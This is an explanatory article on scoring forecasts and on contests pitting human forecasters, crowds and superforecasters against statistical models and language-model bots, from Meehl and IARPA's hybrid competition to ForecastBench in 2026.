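# Human versus Model Forecasting Contests: What They Show about Machine Judgment

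## How are human and machine forecasts scored against each other?

In a forecasting contest, organisers ask several forecasters the same questions about future events, record their answers before the outcomes are known, and score them afterwards. Researchers have run such contests between people and machines since the 1920s, at first using simple formulas, later machine-learning systems, and in recent years often large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The contests cover geopolitics, clinical trials, attempts to replicate published findings, new experiments and elections. They matter partly because many decisions depend on predictions, and scored forecasts are one of the few kinds of hard evidence on whether to trust a machine's predictions.

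A typical question has a Yes or No answer and a deadline. Metaculus, a website where people and programs forecast public events, asked in its spring 2026 contest whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15. Forecasters reply with a probability. Once the answer is clear, the organisers "resolve" the question as Yes or No and calculate the scores.

### The Brier score

The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Scores range from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for complete certainty in the wrong answer, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for total ignorance.

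Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Under the scoring schemes of the day, he wrote, a forecaster could often gain by "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, by forecasting something other than what he expected. Brier wanted a score that would remove this incentive. Statisticians now call such a score a proper scoring rule.

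A poorly chosen scoring rule can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. One such rule scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, with higher being better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to a fair die and the question "Will I roll a 6?" The honest forecast of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest forecast of 5% scores 0.80. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the honest forecast does best, averaging 0.139, compared with 0.153 for the 5% forecast and 0.157 for an overcautious 30% forecast.

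If an event has probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. A forecast 10 points away from *q* raises the expected score by 0.01, and one 30 points away raises it by 0.09. Brier expected a forecaster to learn that he was "fooling nobody but himself" after a little experience of writing down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them.

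Brier's example covered ten forecasts of rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19. Answering 30% every time, which is the base rate (how often an outcome has occurred in similar cases), would have scored 0.42. Any forecaster with skill should score lower than that.

The figures in that example are on a different scale from the ones above. Brier added the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones on a Yes or No question. His 0.19 is 0.095 on the scale from 0 to 1. Some contests still use the older scale, and a reader who doesn't notice can mistake a good forecaster for a mediocre one.

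Scores from two contests can't be compared directly, even on the same scale. If one set of questions covers events that happen 5% of the time and another covers events that happen half the time, a forecaster who knows only the base rates scores 0.0475 on the first set and 0.25 on the second. An expert who scored 0.20 on the second set would have shown more skill than a novice who scored 0.05 on the first, because only the expert beat the base-rate score. Comparison is even harder when forecasters choose their own questions, because, as *Scoring Rules*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, points out, some may have picked easier ones.

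A good Brier score does not guarantee useful advice, because it counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, and in medicine they rarely are. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives the example of a condition that one patient in five has, which is fatal if doctors miss it and easy to cure if they find it. One test catches 95% of the sick but also flags half of the healthy. Another catches only half of the sick but flags just 5% of the healthy. Any sensible doctor would choose the first test, but the second has a much better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41.

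### Head-to-head scores

The simplest way to account for differences in question difficulty is to compare two forecasters only on questions they both answered. The head-to-head score does this by dividing the probability the first forecaster gave to the actual outcome by the probability the second gave it, then multiplying the natural log of that ratio by 100. A positive score favours the first forecaster. For example, if the first said 60%, the second said 75%, and the answer was Yes, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. If the answer was No, their probabilities for that outcome were 40% and 25%, so the score is 100 × ln(0.40/0.25), or about +47.

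A score of zero means the two forecasters did equally well. An average of −11 over many questions means the first forecaster typically gave the true outcome about 10% less probability than the second, for instance 60% where the second gave 67%. Question difficulty largely cancels out because both forecasters answer the same questions. Metaculus also publishes a peer score, which averages this comparison over everyone else who answered the question. The peer scores on any one question add up to zero.

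Log scoring penalizes extreme errors far more heavily than the Brier score, which squares them. Suppose the log score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one point if the event happens and loses 230 points if it doesn't. In the second case, the Brier score worsens only from 0.980 to 0.998. One overconfident forecast can therefore ruin an otherwise good record under log scoring, and the two rules can rank the same forecasters differently. To limit such losses, Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

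### Calibration and discrimination

A single score does not distinguish between two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The table below uses invented data for three people who answer the same ten questions, five of which resolve Yes.

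| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Average forecast when the answer was Yes / No | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% on all ten | 5 of 10 | 50% / 50% | 0.250 |
| Bob | 80% on five, 20% on five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the second | 68% / 32% | 0.160 |
| Cat | 95% on five, 35% on five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the second | 83% / 47% | 0.1825 |

Ann has perfect calibration, since half of her 50% events happened, but no discrimination. Bob is just as well calibrated and can also tell likely events from unlikely ones, with a 36-point gap between his average forecasts on the two kinds of question. Cat sorts the questions as Bob does, with the same 36-point gap, but each of her forecasts is 15 points too high. This poor calibration makes her Brier score worse than Bob's by 0.15², or 0.0225.

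Cat's fault is much easier to fix than Ann's. Anyone who has seen Cat's record can subtract 15 points from her next forecast, but no adjustment to Ann's forecasts will show which events are likelier. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* analyses a contest from the third quarter of 2024 in which the bots had both faults. The median forecast of ten professional forecasters was 36 points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No. For the median of the nine best bots, the gap was 21 points, at a time when the models in use included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bots also leaned towards Yes, as events they put at 29% happened 12% of the time. Metaculus judged that a simple correction could remove this lean. The smaller gap was the more serious weakness, because it meant that the bots were worse at telling which events were likelier.

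Brier had already noticed the distinction in 1950. He compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed and found that the forecaster needed to adjust his scale. He added that agreement between forecast and observed rates was not enough, and that the most useful forecasts were correct ones near 0 or 100%. Meteorologists still check these qualities separately, as Wilson's training slides, *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, show.

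### Who competes

The simplest human contestant is a lone expert, such as a doctor who estimates one patient's chance of recovery. More often, organisers collect forecasts from a crowd and combine them into one, called an aggregate, usually by taking the median. Wilson and Bash, who analyse contests for Metaculus, take the median on yes-or-no questions and average the forecasters' probability distributions on questions with numerical answers. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, and the label comes from tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. Their aggregate is about the toughest human opponent available. A prediction market combines opinions by letting people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs. A contract that pays $1 and sells for 63 cents implies a probability of about 63%.

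A statistical model is a formula or machine-learning system fitted to structured past data, such as a table of old clinical trials and their results. A language model works from text, so it can take a question in ordinary words and reply with a probability. A bot is an automated forecaster that runs on one or more language models, usually with a news search attached. A hybrid forecast combines human and machine judgment, whether a person revises the model's number or the organisers average the human and machine forecasts.

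Beating one person means much less than beating a crowd's median, because combining forecasts usually improves the score. If two people forecast an event at 90% and 50% and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09. The improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts and would be the same if the event had not happened. An average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, and it gains more the more they disagree. The median lacks this guarantee but usually behaves similarly. According to the Metaculus FAQ, the site's community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent predictions, beats most of its contributors because it is less noisy, less biased and updated more often.

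A model can outperform nearly everyone in a crowd and still lose to the crowd's combined forecast. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with news search finished 33rd against 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. Yet the professionals' team forecast had beaten the bots' team forecast in every comparison Metaculus had made by then. The ranking also favors entrants who answer many questions, because Metaculus adds up each entrant's peer scores and counts an unanswered question as zero. A bot that answers nearly everything can therefore pass many people who tried a handful of questions. Against the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the same bot again placed 33rd, below the middle.

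Comparisons can be skewed in the machine's favour in other ways. If fifty bots enter, one will probably do well by luck, and picking the winner afterwards makes the whole field look better than it is. Metaculus avoided this in 2024 by choosing its team of top bots on one set of questions and testing them against the professionals on another. Researchers also often run backtests, in which a language model forecasts questions that have already resolved. The model is supposed to be kept from the answers, but they can still reach it through its training text or a news search, a fault known as leakage. To prevent this, Metaculus uses live questions, whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted.

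### When outcomes are scarce

All of these scores need many outcomes. Feedback is sparse when outcomes are too few, too late or too ambiguous to show who judges well. Weather forecasters get frequent feedback. Brier tested his score on rain forecasts for six-hour periods, which can supply four outcomes a day and well over a thousand a year, so a forecaster with a bad habit will see it in the scores within months. A government adviser who estimates once a decade whether a war will spread may collect only three or four outcomes over a career, each from a war unlike the last.

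A single outcome reveals little about which forecaster is better. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one adviser says 60% while another, overconfident, says 80%. The overconfident adviser scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. After a hundred independent events of the same kind, the overconfident adviser would be ahead less than one time in fifty.

Delayed or vaguely defined outcomes can hinder scoring as much as small samples. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes both problems in student admissions. A university wants to admit people who will fulfil themselves in the profession, but nobody has defined that outcome precisely, and even with a definition the university would have to wait at least twenty years after graduation to measure it. Forecasts can also look accurate because they help bring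 about their own outcomes. In Dawes's example, a waiter who decides that certain customers tip badly serves them less attentively and gets a small tip.

### Where the contest began

The scientific argument over people and formulas took shape in psychology with Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. As Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl asked whether a clinician or a rule based on past rates predicts better when both have the same data and only a few outcomes are possible. His earliest evidence was a 1928 parole study in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners a point for each of 21 favourable factors. The totals predicted at least as well as two prison psychiatrists did. Most of the dozen or so other studies Meehl cited had similar results.

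Dawes showed that even a crude formula can forecast better than experts. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings faculty gave later, though only 23 students could be compared. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48. Across several studies, random weights did about as well as formulas that copied the experts' own weights, so long as each factor counted in the right direction. Dawes concluded that experts know which facts matter but combine them badly. A formula at least gives identical cases identical forecasts.

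William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 such comparisons in a meta-analysis. According to Recht, the formula was clearly ahead in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. The results may be less clear-cut in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributed differences between doctors and rules largely to their different thresholds for a positive diagnosis.

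The most famous objection appears in Meehl's own book. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the forecast to nearly zero, while the table still gives 90%. Meehl accepted that people can spot a rare decisive fact. He replied that one should count how often they are right when they claim to have spotted one, and ignore them if they still do worse than the table.

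Recht thinks the contest favours the formula almost by definition. When the data are fixed and performance is judged on average, forecasting the group's outcome rate gives the best Brier score for a group of identical-looking cases. This holds only while the future resembles the past, and Recht notes that medical risk scores can go unrevised for decades after they stop working well.

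## Did statistical models or crowds win at geopolitical forecasting?

Geopolitical forecasting covers wars, elections, epidemics, oil prices and interest rates, usually over weeks or months. In 2019 US intelligence paid for a contest that tested crowds and statistical models on the same questions. The models beat the average human forecast but narrowly lost to the best combination of human forecasts. A hybrid of people and models scored about 10% better than a crowd without models, but most of that gain seems to have come from using more people and combining their answers better.

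### Experts, rules and volunteers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already shown that individual experts forecast poorly. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he spent about twenty years collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They typically estimated the chances that something, such as a country's military spending, would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, their forecasts were only slightly better than giving every outcome the same chance. Simple rules that assumed a recent trend would continue beat the experts, and formal statistical models did better still.

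Tetlock tested his rules against individual experts rather than crowds. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had five teams compete to forecast hundreds of events. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about events between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability estimate was between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteer forecasters won every year.

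*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Good Judgment Project improved its crowd's forecasts. The project tested volunteers to find good forecasters, gave them training that improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year, and had them discuss questions in teams of 10 to 15. The best 2% each year became superforecasters. The project also "extremized" its combined forecasts by pushing the average away from 50%, for instance from 70% to 90%. This helps when people hold different pieces of evidence for the same answer, because their average understates what they know together. If they have all read the same news, extremizing only makes the forecast overconfident.

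The project had no statistical forecasts for most of the questions, so its victories are not evidence that crowds beat models. Mellers and colleagues explain why such forecasts were scarce. Researchers can fit a formula to the records of thousands of psychiatric patients, which include blood tests, test scores and work histories. An analyst who wants to know whether the Syrian civil war will spread can study only that war and a few earlier ones that differed from it in many ways.

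### The first trial, 2018

IARPA's next programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested whether models could improve a crowd's forecasts. IARPA chose teams from HRL Laboratories, Raytheon's BBN subsidiary and the University of Southern California, according to the trade news site ExecutiveBiz. The California team built SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), a website where people made forecasts, sometimes while looking at a model's forecast. Software then combined the human and machine forecasts into one.

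In *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, Beger and Ward (2018) analyse 48,931 forecasts on 156 questions from the competition's first trial, which ran from March to September 2018. They had built the team's statistical models, which produced forecasts for only 49 of the questions. The human forecasters were volunteers and paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. On Brier's older scale, which runs from 0 to 2, the average scores were 0.32 for volunteers, 0.39 for the models and 0.43 for paid workers.

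Those averages are biased in the models' favor because people also answered questions that had no data series, and did worse on them. The table below covers only questions with a model forecast.

| Forecaster | Information on the site | Average Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Question only | 0.28 |
| Volunteers | Chart of past data | 0.23 |
| Volunteers | Chart and model forecast | 0.32 |
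| Paid workers | Question only | 0.39 |
| Paid workers | Chart and model forecast | 0.38 |
| Statistical model | Past data | 0.39 |

On these questions the paid workers tied with the models, and the volunteers beat both. The volunteers who saw a model forecast did worse than those who saw only a chart, but it is hard to attribute the gap to the forecasts, because the chart-only volunteers also did best on questions that had no chart. Something else about that group may explain its lead, but Beger and Ward could not find the cause.

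People gave the models little weight. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, compared SAGE users who saw model forecasts with users who saw only charts. They estimated that people gave 86% of the weight to their own view and 14% to the model's. Someone whose own forecast was 40% and who saw a model forecast of 70% would move to about 44%. Skilled forecasters gave a model more weight on the questions where it was likely to beat most people. Among less skilled users this tendency was not statistically significant, and they were more inclined to follow a model when it agreed with them.

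The models did best on questions that required tedious counting. On two questions about killings by Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, they scored 0.36, against 0.50 for paid workers and 0.65 for volunteers (lower is better). They also led on two questions about hacking incidents. Forecasters need to add up separate incident records to get a usable data series for such questions, and SAGE's software did this automatically.

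People did better on food prices and oil production. Iraq's official oil figures came out each month in PDF reports that software could not easily read, so the team used another source. Its numbers were so far off that they indicated the wrong answer. Beger and Ward warn that luck could explain some of these differences, since there were so few questions of each type.

### The second trial, 2019

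The second trial is stronger evidence, because it had more questions and a separate control group. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, report on its 398 questions, which ran from April to November 2019. All the forecasters came from Mechanical Turk and earned $20 a week for at least five forecasts, plus prizes for accuracy. The SAGE team randomly assigned its 547 users to three versions of the site:

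- 190 people saw past data and news articles about the question.
- 158 people saw the same data plus a model's forecast.
- 199 people could also adjust the model, for instance by changing the range of data it used.

IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people from the same pool, who used a different website with no charts or models. Charts and model forecasts existed for only 177 questions, so even people with access to the models had no model forecast for more than half the questions they answered.

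IARPA did not let teams build models by hand for individual questions, and a new data source sometimes arrived only a few hours before the questions that used it. SAGE's software therefore had to read each question, find the right data series and project it forward. Its main method, ARIMA, predicts a series from its own recent values and changes. Another, exponential smoothing, averages past values, giving the most weight to recent ones. Both methods produce a distribution of possible future values, which the software converted into probabilities. If 30% of the distribution for the oil price lies above $70, the forecast for "Will oil close above $70?" is 30%.

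The best model, which the team picked from 28 candidates, averaged the ARIMA and exponential smoothing forecasts. It clearly beat more complex methods, including a neural network. About 55% of the questions had no obvious data series, and the models for those questions either covered few of them or forecast badly.

SAGE combined the newest 40% of forecasts on each question, giving less weight to the older ones among them. It gave more weight to people who had a good record, updated often in small steps or wrote longer explanations. It then pushed the combined probabilities closer to 0 or 1, though only slightly in the version that scored best. That version gave a model's forecast the same weight as the forecasts of eight people of average skill on questions with a data series, and four on other questions.

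Under this rule, a model has less influence when more people answer. Suppose a question has a data series, the model forecasts 80%, and the people, all of average skill, forecast 60%. With 24 people, the combined forecast before any extremizing is (24 × 60% + 8 × 80%) / 32, or 65%. With eight people it is 70%, and with two it is 76%.

### Who won

SAGE and the control side could each submit up to 100 versions of their combined forecast, 40 of them official. SAGE's best official version scored 0.3065 and the control side's scored 0.3398. The gap of 0.0333 is about 10% of the control score but only about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions.

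Benjamin and colleagues also compared the models with people on the 153 questions where every model had a forecast. The two main models beat the average human forecast but fell slightly behind the best combination of forecasts from people who had not seen the models. They fell behind partly because of a few very bad forecasts, some caused by faulty data.

Across questions, the correlation between the best model's scores and the crowd's was only 0.3, so the model and the crowd often did badly on different questions, which is when averaging their forecasts helps most. Knowing in advance which forecast to trust on each question would help even more, but the team found no feature of the questions that clearly showed this. Late in the trial, they trained a program to identify questions on which a model would beat the crowd. Given one such question and one on which the crowd won, the program correctly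 identified which was which about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Seeing a model's forecast helped only skilled forecasters. Benjamin and colleagues adjusted the scores for difficulty so that 0 is average and lower is better. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw the model scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for skilled controls. The typical control forecaster, who had neither charts nor models, did better than the typical member of any SAGE group. Users who could adjust the model rarely did.

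### Where the 10% came from

The best SAGE version used the control group's forecasts as well as its own users', so it drew on 1,085 people against the control group's 538. The contest therefore did not cleanly compare people with models to people without them. The team later rebuilt the forecast, adding one component at a time to see what each contributed.

| What the combined forecast included | Lead over the best control forecast | Share of the full lead |
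|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, combined SAGE's way | 0.010 | 31% |
| The same, plus SAGE users' forecasts | 0.032 | 97% |
| The same, plus the models' forecasts | 0.0333 | 100% |

Adding the models at the end therefore improved the score by about 0.001. SAGE's formula did better mainly because it extremized less than the others, especially early in the season. A crowd without machine forecasts could have used the same formula.

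The middle step, which accounts for about two-thirds of the lead, is harder to interpret. It doubled the number of people, but 357 of the newcomers could also see model forecasts on some questions, so the step includes any help they got from the models. Users to whom SAGE had given a half-hour lesson in forecasting also outscored untrained users by more than half a standard deviation. The order of the steps matters too, because a model added after 1,085 people has little left to correct.

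The same team found a larger benefit from the models in a separate estimate, which covered only questions for which its strongest model had a forecast. On those questions, the combined forecast of people who had seen model forecasts scored 6% better than that of people who had not. Adding the models' own forecasts to the combination improved the score by another 2% to 3%. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own.

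The average person gained nothing from seeing a model. The 6% gain may be because skilled people did benefit, and the combined forecast gives them extra weight. The figures from Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the models probably helped a little, mostly through the people who saw them. This is weaker than their claim that including the models was "key to improving accuracy".

The human competition was also fairly weak. Every forecaster in 2019 was a paid online worker. In 2018, such workers had only tied with the models, while volunteers beat the models comfortably. The 2019 trial had no separate team of superforecasters, so it cannot show whether the models would have improved such a team's forecasts.

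*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition's data, produced results more favorable to the models. It converted the forecasts of 111 people and the best SAGE model on 52 yes-or-no questions into Yes or No answers. The model was right more often than a majority vote of three people, or even of fifteen. The paper also tested a hybrid in which one person and the model answer separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. The hybrid beat the three-person vote by about 10 percentage points and needed 28% fewer human answers, but the model alone still did better.

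These results are compatible with the crowd's narrow win in 2019. An equal vote among paid workers is a much weaker benchmark than SAGE's weighted combination, and all 52 questions had a model forecast. Berger and colleagues also chose the model because it had performed best in the competition, which gives it some benefit of hindsight.

### The cold-start problem

SAGE was meant to give more weight to whoever had forecast well, but at the start nobody had a record, which Benjamin and colleagues call the cold-start problem. The system had to submit a forecast on every open question each day, but questions stayed open for 87 days on average, so few had resolved in the first months.

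The results were also noisy. In the 2018 trial, the models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.36, so a model's average over 20 independent questions is typically off by about 0.08 through luck alone. That is more than twice the gap between the best SAGE and control forecasts. Even after 100 questions, the typical error is 0.036. The SAGE team found that the ranking of its models settled only late in the trial.

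The team started with weights that had worked on old questions and let some versions adjust them as results came in. Most of the more complex methods, which tried to learn the weights from data, did worse than this simple rule because they had too little data. New kinds of question kept arriving during the season, and each brought the same shortage.

Mellers and colleagues describe a method for identifying accurate human forecasters before any question resolves. People whose answers are closest to the crowd's combined forecast tend to be among the most accurate, and a small group chosen this way can match a large crowd. The method works only if the crowd is roughly right, so it cannot expose a mistake that nearly everyone shares.

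### When people are scarce

Models may be most useful when there are too few human forecasters. To simulate a shortage, the SAGE team deleted random users from its data and recalculated the combined forecast. The score worsened as the team removed more users, but much less so when the forecast included the models. Benjamin and colleagues consider this the main benefit of the hybrid, since the same number of people could cover more questions, but they say the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

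Choosing forecasters carefully also saved effort, even without the models. In another simulation, the team repeatedly dropped the weakest forecasters and limited the number of forecasts on popular questions. A simple average of the remaining 38% of forecasts scored 0.375, compared with 0.397 for the full set.

### Rival teams and models of war

SAGE's rivals published far less about their results. HRL Laboratories' *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2017) describes a system called MATRICS that used incentives to keep its human forecasters working, and Raytheon (2018) valued its contract at $14.5 million. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* summary reports a 10% gain in accuracy over the human-only baseline, which matches SAGE's result. The summary does not break the gain down by team, so it does not show whether another design did better.

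Researchers have since built much more detailed models of armed conflict, but the field's prediction competitions compare models with each other, not with human forecasters. The Violence Early Warning System, a research project, runs one in which entrants forecast monthly deaths for whole countries and for small squares on a map, and the organisers score them against benchmark models. In an earlier competition, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) found that combining all the entries gave a better forecast than the average entry, much as it does with human crowds. According to *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), predictions of conflict deaths are still so uncertain that their practical use is limited.

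The best evidence directly comparing models with people on conflict is still a handful of questions from the 2018 trial, based on ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. On four questions with five possible answers each, the models scored 0.37, well ahead of paid workers at 0.55 and volunteers at 0.79 (lower is better). On seven yes-or-no questions from the same database, volunteers did best at 0.40, followed by paid workers at 0.53 and the models at 0.61. Beger and Ward suspect the models did poorly on the yes-or-no questions because of how their software turned a projected count into a probability of Yes.

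## Have language models caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench?

The statistical models in IARPA's competition could forecast only questions that had a data series behind them. Language models can attempt any question written in ordinary words, so researchers can test them on the same range of events as human forecasters. The main test against superforecasters is ForecastBench, a public contest that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were likely about as accurate as the superforecasters.

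That verdict is an estimate, because the superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and the systems of 2026 answered later questions. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### How the contest works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that avoids leakage by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Every two weeks, software draws a new set of questions from a large bank. Every night, it checks which have resolved and updates a public leaderboard. By October 2025 each set had 500 questions, split evenly between "dataset" and "market" questions.

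Dataset questions come from regularly updated sources such as Yahoo Finance and ACLED, the conflict database that also supplied questions for the 2018 trial. Software generates the questions by filling in a template with current figures. One question was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

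Market questions come from Metaculus, Polymarket, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people already forecast or trade on them. Examples include whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date, and whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasters give one probability per question. In the original design, the software scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the platform's latest crowd forecast, which rewarded agreement with the crowd until the outcome was known.

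The overall score is the average of a forecaster's dataset score and market score, so each type counts for half.

### The 2024 baseline

Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each of them 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, the superforecasters could see each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts, and eight on average. The researchers also paid 500 members of the public to answer 20 questions each in an hour. For each group, they used the median forecast on a question as the group's forecast.

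| Forecaster (July 2024) | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The best model was therefore about as good as the public and clearly worse than the superforecasters. Giving the models news articles did not help. The models did worst on questions about pairs of events, such as whether the stock market would hit a record and the economy would enter a recession, both together. On a set that included such pairs, the best model scored 0.130. The superforecasters scored 0.076, even though they had forecast only the individual events and the researchers had multiplied those forecasts as if the events were unrelated.

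### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in ForecastBench scores. The Institute therefore adjusts each score for how hard the question was.

For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market price implied a 60% chance, a forecaster said 70%, and the event happened, the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.3² − 0.4² = −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

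Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty and the forecasters' skill together. Suppose superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.02 on the 2026 questions. The Institute would then estimate that superforecasters lead the new model by 0.01. This works only if the old model was as good in 2026 as in 2024, but its knowledge goes out of date. When a comparison runs through several models, the errors from each link also add up.

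The comparison includes few results from superforecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the contest's public data, reports that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Those 57 count as much towards the superforecasters' overall score as 521 results on dataset questions.

### How the gap closed

| Published | Best AI system at the time | Superforecasters' lead (Brier points) |
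|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.026 (unadjusted) |
| October 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.020 |
| January 2026 | Grok 4.20 (preview) and Cassi AI, tied | 0.017 |
| July 2026 | Cassi AI | Not statistically significant |

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported adjusted scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The public's median forecast had fallen from second to 22nd on the leaderboard in a year. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and on that trend they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with an uncertainty range of December 2025 to January 2028.

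The Institute had just opened the contest to outside teams, which could use any tools. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, described the two best entries in January 2026. Elon Musk's xAI gave its Grok model web search and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, built a longer pipeline that broke each question into smaller ones, searched for recent news, collected forecasts from several models and had another model weigh their reasoning.

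By July 2026 Cassi's system led the AI entries. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. A test with few questions can easily miss a real difference, so these results do not prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so.

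AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the Institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Early rankings there can change. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that four Google DeepMind models had been ahead of the superforecasters in March, but three had since fallen behind as more questions resolved.

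The published scores can also mislead when compared across months. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has used a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. In April the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters had fallen to 75.6, behind Cassi at 76.6, even though their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the drop to the conversion of adjusted scores into the index, which adds back the market's average error on all questions. That average had risen by 37% because newer questions were harder. The superforecasters' lead over the market price was 0.0173 throughout.

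### Good Judgment's objections

The strongest critic of the parity claim is Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. It sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people still forecast better than models. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, is also one of the researchers behind ForecastBench.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, objected that the contest compares steadily improving AI systems with a "frozen" human baseline from 2024. The Institute had already acknowledged this weakness and warned that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time. It also said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The new superforecaster round is meant to address the problem, but Good Judgment expects a round with the same design to have the same flaws.

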